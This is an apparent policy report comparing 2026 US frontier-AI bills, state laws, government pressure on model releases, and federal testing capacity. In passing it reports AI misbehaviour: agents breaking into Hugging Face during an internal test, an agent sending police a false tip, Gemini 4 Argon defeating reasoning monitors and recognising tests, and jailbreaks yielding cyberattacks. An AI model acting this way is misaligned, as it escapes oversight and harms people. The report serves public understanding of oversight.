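In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy drafted it, and Maloy's support makes it bipartisan. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would need a firmer legal basis for this role, since the Commerce Department now runs it without a statute establishing it. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law, according to DLA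 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime (press release, Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues think it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the administration had no legal power to forbid the sales when it approved GPT-5.6's first customers.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. Congress would need to change those definitions to make sure the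 law covered incidents like the one that prompted it.

Senators have been negotiating another bill without publishing a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar want to legally require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, a procedure that Lutnick's June letters did not give Anthropic.

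### How the FRONTIER Act would judge a company's limits

AI companies already write safety frameworks. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and an outside auditor would check each year whether they had done so. A "large" developer is one that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

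A company could pass that audit with a weak framework, because the auditor checks only whether the company kept its own promises. The bill therefore adds a second review for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The review would include models the developer used only internally.

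Anthropic judged Mythos Preview by the intended meaning of its biological-weapons threshold rather than the literal text. An auditor would have asked whether this reading broke the policy, while a verifier would have asked whether the safeguards were good enough, whatever the policy said. The verifier's question matters more for the public, but it is harder to answer. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could weigh a medical breakthrough against a small chance of disaster very differently.

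The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to please the developer. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit this, and the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a narrower emergency power than the one Lutnick claimed in June. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human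 oversight or escaping its controls.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had found only minor, known software flaws, which would probably not have met this test. Anthropic also argued that weaker AI models could find the same flaws, but this defence would have helped less, because the bill disregards information only if the public can already get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A jailbreak that gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart might well have justified an emergency order.

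A new statutory power would not remove the government's existing means of pressure. The Commerce Department could try to use export controls again unless Congress also limited them, and White House officials could still make private requests. But a company that disliked the result could at least point to the procedure Congress had chosen.

### A jailbreak during the NSA's 30-day review

The American AI Security Act sets a deadline for the reviewer. Suppose a company gives the NSA a new model on 1 March, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The company cannot release the model yet. On 11 March, an outside tester reports a jailbreak that makes the model write working cyberattacks.

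The NSA has until 31 March to finish its evaluation. Its specialists can try the jailbreak themselves to find out whether it enables a serious attack or produces only routine defensive work. They can also test whether the model would help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If they need longer, they can extend the review to 30 April. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* confirms that the bill allows only one extension.

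If the NSA recommends a new classifier to block the jailbreak, the company must generally install it before releasing the model. But the company may release the model with the jailbreak unfixed if the government has not completed the review by 30 April. It might still have a reason to wait under its own safety framework or another law.

This default keeps an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also makes the safeguard depend on the agency's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a different proposal with a similar default, under which CAISI would review models. The review requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If several companies submitted models in the same month, the reviewers might have to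 choose which one to examine properly.

A jailbreak discovered after release, like the one in Fable 5, would be harder to deal with, because the review before launch would already have ended. The bill requires another review only before a company deploys a substantially modified model. If a new classifier counted as a substantial modification, the repaired model might have to wait up to 60 days. In the meantime, the company would have to keep selling the vulnerable version or withdraw it. The Commerce Department could avoid this by exempting urgent repairs in the detailed rules.

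A compulsory review might also delay models for longer than officials did in June, when the public waited less than three weeks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". Companies might accept a longer wait if they knew when it would end, but they would have to wait for every covered model, including those that turned out to be harmless.

### What state law already requires

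States have already turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers still write these frameworks themselves, but California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own, so the limits in them are no longer purely voluntary. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the way California carries out the law will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

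California and New York chiefly require companies to disclose what they are doing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

Congress has to decide whether a federal law should replace these duties. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft on 4 June, would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The office also expected California to lose its requirement that developers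 publish summaries of their training data, and parts of its law on watermarking AI content. States could still regulate how people use AI.

Supporters of federal regulation disliked this bargain. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legality of the June order, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he concluded that overriding so many state laws would do more harm than good. In Roll Call, Carson called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" because they had acted while Congress stalled.

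Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the provision before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, to cover only the catastrophic risks in the federal framework. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Trahan's office said the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Carson's group still objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also complained that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

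On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revised bill that would go further by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Federal rules would then be a minimum, which would protect the public if Congress passed a weak law or failed to update it. Companies would get less of what they want from a federal statute, since states could still add stricter duties.

### The November elections and the veto

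The midterm elections made a federal law more likely to pass Congress, though not necessarily to take effect. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027, Democrats can decide which bills receive hearings and votes. Lieu will join the House leadership, and Senator Maria Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as head of the Senate Commerce Committee. Under Cantwell's October framework, a federal standards agency would set safety rules, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will enter the House.

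An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is limited evidence of demand for safety rules because the question combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, which people often oppose because of their use of land, water and electricity.

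The new majority may also disagree about procedure. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January will expire with the current Congress, so Lieu has pressed for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then.

Trump could veto any bill that passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A few House Republicans, including Moran, Maloy and Mike Lawler (Gottheimer's co-sponsor), have sponsored or co-sponsored bills on frontier AI, but many more would have to defy the president. His term runs until January 2029, so the next Congress will face the same problem throughout its two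 years.

Trump has given little sign of changing his mind. In September he suggested that industry leaders were calling for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He might still sign a law if it gave him something he wanted, most obviously federal control over state AI laws, which he tried to weaken by executive order in December 2025. But the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would all leave stronger state laws in place, so Democrats would have to give up a protection they had just gained. They could also attach AI rules to legislation that Trump needs. In November, members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

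State governments may act first. Democrats won enough governorships to hold 30, and gained full control of six more states. New laws there could make the companies more interested in a federal statute, because complying with many different state laws would be expensive.

### Whether a statute would come too late

Opponents of new legislation say Congress is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Joel Thayer, who defended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, argued in Townhall that the Accord "beats years of rulemaking". Trump and the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei published his September essay calling for slower AI development. Thayer also thinks the Accord avoids halting American work while China continues.

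Congress's record supports the complaint. The Great American AI Act would have needed review by as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act separately. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Saxena reported that Obernolte himself called it "a frustratingly slow process". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill the following week. Thune was still working on one in October.

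A law also takes time to carry out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials up to 180 days to write the main rules. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait".

Supporters reply that Congress can move faster when it wants to. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their draft into a bill, but introducing a bill is easier than passing one. A better reply is that a statute can give officials emergency powers at once and leave the slower work for later. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

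Congress can also pass a law without writing a specific test into it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because licensed verifiers could update their methods as models changed. Fathom helped develop the idea, so it has an interest in the bill's success. But it also said the government would need more ways than the bill provides to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

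Congress can have both a quick agreement and a slower law. Companies could follow voluntary terms while officials wrote the rules, and the experience might improve the rules. But an agreement could also hurt supporters of a statute by making legislation look less urgent. When Schiff criticized self-policing nine days after the Accord, Trump was already presenting the Accord as an alternative to regulation.

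### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

A second objection is that licensing favours rich companies. OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers and evaluators, and withstand a month's delay, more easily than a new competitor can. A start-up that needs approval before its first sale might run out of money while it waits. This advantage could partly explain the large companies' enthusiasm for federal rules, although they also have better reasons for it.

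The risk to small developers depends on the bill. Under the MONITOR Act, every covered model would need approval before release, so a newcomer would bear the cost before earning anything from the model. The FRONTIER Act would let most models go on sale without permission, and its sponsors tied the heaviest duties to large spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says this would let smaller companies spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. A small developer that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to publish a safety report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a verifier.

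The government could also reduce the burden by running the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Informal pressure is also biased towards large companies. Altman and Amodei could take their complaints directly to senior officials in June, but the founder of a small company might not get a meeting.

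Exempting small companies is also risky, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, and a dangerous model might one day fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. Under the July text, officials could raise that threshold but would need another act of Congress to lower it.

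## Who imposed which restriction: the 2026 releases compared

The effect of a federal statute would depend on what companies would do without government pressure. Companies rarely mention pressure when they announce a restriction, and officials describe even firm requests as voluntary, so we can't tell from their statements alone whether the government changed what the public received.

### A test with four parts

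A better way to determine who imposed a restriction is to check who proposed it first, what legal force backed it, what the company had otherwise planned, and which safeguard or access rule changed afterwards.

The company's earlier plan matters most, because pressure has an effect only if the company would otherwise have done something else. The best evidence of a plan is a launch that has already happened, as with Fable 5. Who first proposed the restriction also matters, although a company may propose one to avoid an order. A demand's legal force indicates how serious the consequences of refusing would have been. The last part of the test is whether the pressure or meetings changed the product.

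In the table, "company alone" means the company proposed the limit and no official is known to have altered it. "Government alone" means officials proposed it and the company had planned something else. "Both" means each side probably shaped the terms. The confidence level is an estimate of how likely the verdict is to hold if more documents are released.

| Model and restriction | Who proposed it first | Legal force | What the company had planned otherwise | What was different afterwards | Verdict | Confidence |
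|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview:** chosen defenders only, from April | Anthropic | None | No other launch plan is known | No general release; partners could use it only for cybersecurity | Company alone | High |
| **Fable 5:** off the market for 18 days in June | Officials, after Amazon's report | Export-control order | General sale, already under way | A new classifier that blocks more requests | Government alone | High |
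| **Mythos 5:** chosen organisations only, from June | Anthropic; officials then narrowed the list | Export-control order until 30 June | Access for trusted partners in the US and abroad | American organisations returned first; others waited for talks with officials | Both | High |
| **GPT-5.6:** approved customers only, 26 June to 9 July | The White House | None | A public launch, on an undisclosed date | Officials cleared each early customer; public sale followed | Government alone | Medium |
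| **GPT-6 Astra:** staged launch in September, with the strongest cyber functions held back | OpenAI | None | Undisclosed | Ordinary customers get little help with exploits; vetted defenders get more | Both | Low |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra:** release cancelled in September | OpenAI | None | A launch in October | No release | Company alone | High |
| **Gemini 4 Argon:** vetted cybersecurity experts first, from 30 September | Google, by its own account | None | Undisclosed | The public waited 13 days; no change to the safeguards is known | Unknown | Low |

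Government pressure clearly changed the releases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. All three cases date from June and concerned the models' hacking ability. The public's wait was short, and the lasting changes were smaller: a stricter classifier in Fable 5 and a list of Mythos 5 users that Anthropic had to discuss with officials.

The verdict on Fable 5 covers only its withdrawal. Anthropic alone chose the classifiers that the model launched with. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. Those safeguards affected customers for as long as the model was on sale, so counting verdicts would understate Anthropic's role in restricting the model.

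The verdict on Mythos Preview applies only to its April launch, when Anthropic restricted access on its own. Officials were already approving a list of Mythos users before the June order.

The verdict on GPT-5.6 has only medium confidence because OpenAI never disclosed the launch plan it abandoned. OpenAI might have started with selected customers anyway, as it did with Astra. Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote the threshold and designed the safeguards, but Astra's first customers came through the Daybreak programme, and CNBC's sources said in July that officials approved Daybreak's partners. If officials had stopped doing so by September, the verdict should be "company alone".

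### Google's two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September, the day after its chief executive signed the Accord at the White House. It would at first release the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* described this as part of the administration's process for examining models before release, and noted that Google gave no date for a public launch.

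On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model. Public access followed safety testing with government and cybersecurity teams, according to a Google statement quoted by Okonji (2026) in *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App*. The statement doesn't establish that officials asked Google to wait, chose any of the first users or could have delayed the launch further. Trump's June executive order allows officials to help a developer choose its early partners, but many details of the resulting process remain confidential, as Tucker (2026) reported in August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

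Google's other releases suggest that it might have staged the launch anyway. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, to select partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In early September it set up a standing scheme for such access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the scheme as open to trusted cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. Early access is meant to give hospitals, telecommunications companies and other defenders a head start on attackers, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. About two weeks after Argon's public launch, Google gave Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity experts first. By then the scheme had 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks,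 a new AI frontier*.

All of these decisions came after the June order, however, so Google may have been anticipating pressure, as OpenAI may have been with Astra.

Commercial reasons could also explain part of the delay. Reuters reported that Google was months late with a new flagship and had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have wanted to announce Argon before it could serve the model to everyone. In its September announcement, it described the model as "rolling out soon".

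GPT-5.6 was also available only to selected customers for 13 days before its public launch. The match could be due to a shared review period or to chance. Google could settle much of this question by publishing its original launch schedule and any changes that officials requested.

### Meta, xAI and models that nobody can recall

If government pressure causes restrictions, companies under less pressure should restrict their models less. Meta and xAI make a natural comparison because neither the June order nor the White House's request to OpenAI concerned them.

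Meta is a partial counterexample because it says it held back a model, with no known federal order or request against it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful.

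There is less evidence about xAI. It is one of five developers with CAISI testing agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed the five in May, and Meta was not among them. White House officials then told CAISI to take down its announcement of the new agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. xAI's agreement let officials examine its Grok models, but it is not evidence that they changed a release.

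Both companies' models were also weaker than the ones that worried officials. On an index of nine benchmarks that Hindustan Times reported in the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 50 and Grok 4.7 scored 34. The index measures general ability and is only a rough guide to hacking skill, but the gap matters because officials and company frameworks both reserve their strictest treatment for the most dangerous models. A weak model would therefore attract little pressure and need few restrictions, even if pressure had no effect on what companies do.

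Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every request went through systems it controlled. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can stop offering new downloads, but it can't recall existing copies or force their users to keep a classifier running. Users with enough skill can also retrain the model to refuse less. An order like Lutnick's would therefore have to come before publication to be effective.

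Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. It beat the best American models on some tasks, such as designing web pages, but Moonshot said the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that US officials had considered several ways to limit Chinese models. The Commerce Department looked at putting their makers on a trade blacklist, which could have required Americans to get a licence for the software. Another proposal would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared such measures would stifle innovation won the argument.

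David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued that the campaign against Chinese models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Both companies have a commercial interest in the campaign. But if a freely available model soon matches a restricted one, the restriction gives defenders only a limited time, whoever imposed it.

Moonshot faced far less American pressure than Anthropic and accepted far fewer limits, which is consistent with pressure causing restrictions. But Moonshot also operates in another country, described its model as somewhat weaker, and competes partly by giving that model away. Any of these differences could explain its choice.

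Adding more cases like these would help less than it might seem, because the seven models in the table come from three companies that watch each other closely. OpenAI's choices in September, for example, may have been partly a reaction to Anthropic's experience in June. A convincing comparison would need two models with similar hacking ability and similar owners, only one of which had attracted officials' attention, and no such pair appeared in 2026.

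### Which dangers each side covers

Federal pressure and company limits overlap most on cyberattacks. On other dangers, companies did nearly all the restricting.

| Danger | Federal pressure on frontier models | Company limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | The June order, the GPT-5.6 request and early government access | Thresholds, classifiers and restricted release |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Voluntary testing; no known restriction | Thresholds, classifiers and refusal training |
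| **Loss of control over agents** | A request for incident reports; no known restriction | Monitoring, paused training and one cancelled model |
| **Automated AI research** | No known restriction | Thresholds on paper; some blocked customer requests |
| **Use inside the company before release** | A temporary ban on foreign staff using two models | Internal reviews, paused work and monitoring |

CAISI's evaluations cover biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the center to help agencies judge the risk of AI in chemistry. Officials may have imposed no restriction because they were satisfied with the companies' safeguards, or because nothing as alarming as Mythos had prompted them to act. Without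 published test results, outsiders can't tell which.

Loss of control is harder to test for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard way to measure how safely agents act in the real world, even on a simple task like booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake along the way. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a more worrying case, in which an agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

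Companies mostly rely on monitoring here. Google monitors Argon's reasoning for signs that it is straying from what users want. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Google's 217-page safety report, notes that the model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Argon also recognises tests more often than earlier Gemini models did, so a good result is less reassuring, as with Astra.

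Automated AI research comes closest to having no effective limit from either the government or the companies. Fable 5's classifiers flag customers' requests about building cutting-edge AI, but a developer can still use its own models to do this. Hindustan Times reported that when Google announced Carbon, the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said its researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". OpenAI and Anthropic have written thresholds for this danger, but neither cited one as its reason for any restriction in the first table. No federal official is known to have asked a company to limit automated AI research.

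Federal pressure affected companies' internal use of their models only once, when the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That ban addressed leaks to other countries but did nothing to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. A review shortly before public launch would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

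Federal pressure focused narrowly on cyberattacks, which supports the view that companies decide how to handle most other dangers. But cyberattacks are also the risk that drew attention to the companies' most valuable new models. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers. That concern also applies to the companies, whose capability thresholds mostly cover catastrophes.

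### Who is able to judge a model

To restrict models well, a government needs people who can test them. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the agency's funding at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million government loan to spend over two years.

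Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. AP puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The two ratios use different figures for CAISI's funding, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year, but his bill to establish the center in law provides $20 million.

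The companies don't publish comparable figures for their testing teams, but Anthropic was able to double its Fable 5 safeguards staff within a month. CAISI can't easily expand that quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts it needs could earn more in the private sector. CAISI does have some excellent experts, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but it has so few people that it must choose which models and dangers to examine closely.

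Access is the other constraint, because CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary. Nobody has to act on its findings either. Anthropic's June promises of computing power and early access to safeguards would improve the tests but also make the testers dependent on the company they were testing. Private evaluators have a similar problem, since companies can limit their access or stop using them.

CAISI's published results look weak compared with those of Britain's AISI. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's June models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may partly reflect secrecy, because around the time of those releases, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. Hindustan Times reported that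 CAISI continued its internal work. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was among the companies urging officials to preserve CAISI's role.

More money alone would not give CAISI influence. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on Fable 5's abilities, and his office apparently tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer reports that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among senior officials, advisers and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part in delaying GPT-5.6. The officials who restricted both models had the authority to do so, or at least to ask for restrictions, but they relied little on the government's own testers.

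The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. As of early November, the head of CAISI's parent institute was running the center temporarily.

By then its staff had begun to answer to the White House as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP's sources described an informal version of the arrangement in November. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the testers more money and attention, and might ensure that they are consulted before the next order. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass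 the industry, and outsiders would struggle to detect this while the assessments remain secret.

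## Whether commitments made under government pressure are voluntary

No law required companies to join the agreements on frontier AI that the federal government has made since 2023, and officials in both administrations called them voluntary. But a company may still have little real choice if it expects a refusal to lead to an export-control order, an investigation or a harsher law. How free the companies were depends on what each agreement committed them to and what they risked by declining.

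### The 2023 pledges and the testing agreements

President Biden announced the first agreement in July 2023 with seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models' security internally and with outsiders, to work towards sharing information, and to develop technology that detects AI-generated content. Apple, Nvidia, Palantir and others joined later, bringing the total to 16, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

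Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the administration knew they would not be enough on their own. Three months after the pledges, Biden's executive order required developers to report on their largest models. The companies could therefore expect some regulation when they signed, and may have hoped that early cooperation would soften it. But the pledges contained few explicit rules, and FedScoop found it unclear whether the companies did the work only because of the White House. Testing a product for security flaws also served their own interests.

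The testing agreements went further than Biden's order, which had required only information about the models. From August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let government evaluators examine major new models before and after release. Neither company is known to have withdrawn from its agreement after Trump repealed the order, which is fairly good evidence that they found the testing useful or at least not very burdensome.

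Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had more reason to fear being compelled when they agreed to testing on 5 May 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier. The White House was considering an executive order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Some officials had also compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, so the comparison suggested that developers might soon need permission to release a model, which would be stricter than voluntary testing.

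### Thirty days of early access

The order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker than the officials' May draft. It cut the maximum period of government access to a model from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Both versions ruled out a licence. Trump had refused to sign the earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported.

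Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* emphasises that the 30 days run before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". If a developer plans to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from the start of September, about two months before its public release. They could also help choose the hospitals and banks.

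AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the text of the order, which includes a disclaimer of any right that a company could enforce in court. A developer can decline to take part, but the order gives one that participates no way to sue if officials keep its model for longer than 30 days or mishandle its secrets.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026) reported that some AI executives worried voluntary reviews would turn into stricter controls on releases. The June order on Anthropic's models did not use the new framework, but it showed that the executives were right to worry about compulsion.

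In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order a "rehash" of Biden's 2023 order and of proposals in Congress, and said the administration had hastily dismantled something it now needed to rebuild. Biden's order, however, had been compulsory.

### The framework that companies could read but not copy

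Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the details with developers. The officials finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to companies on 4 August, but had no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The companies had some influence over the text. Officials had shown them a draft and they sent back edits, which suggests real negotiation. At the August meeting, however, the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so companies had to rely on memory, Axios reported. A company without a copy would find it hard to prove later that officials had changed the terms.

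Sources also told Axios that the companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine their models, or exactly which models the framework covered. One source said officials in effect assumed that developers would recognise a new frontier model when they made one. Because the definition was so vague, a careful developer would probably consult officials even about a model the framework might not cover.

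Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

CBS News reported that neither officials nor companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's participation became public because Altman mentioned in September that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". If another developer refused a review and suffered for it, outsiders might never find out, so it is very hard to check whether the framework is as voluntary as officials claim.

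Critics with different politics asked the White House to publish its AI testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules. Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to opaque standards and "case-by-case regulation" in a letter published by Warner's office (2026). Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a hidden framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime. He also thought secrecy would lead people to suspect favouritism whether officials cleared or blocked a model.

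The best reason for secrecy is that details of the hacking tests might help attackers, or help a developer train its model to do well on the tests. Londoño accepted that some details should stay classified but argued that officials could still publish the definition of a covered model and the general criteria. It is hard to see how either would help an attacker. The administration has not moved toward publishing more. It declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

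### The Accord's four undertakings

The Accord is public and much shorter. Trump posted the two-page document on 29 September with the signatures of executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets out four layers of checks for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

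- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other layers and oversees the repairs.

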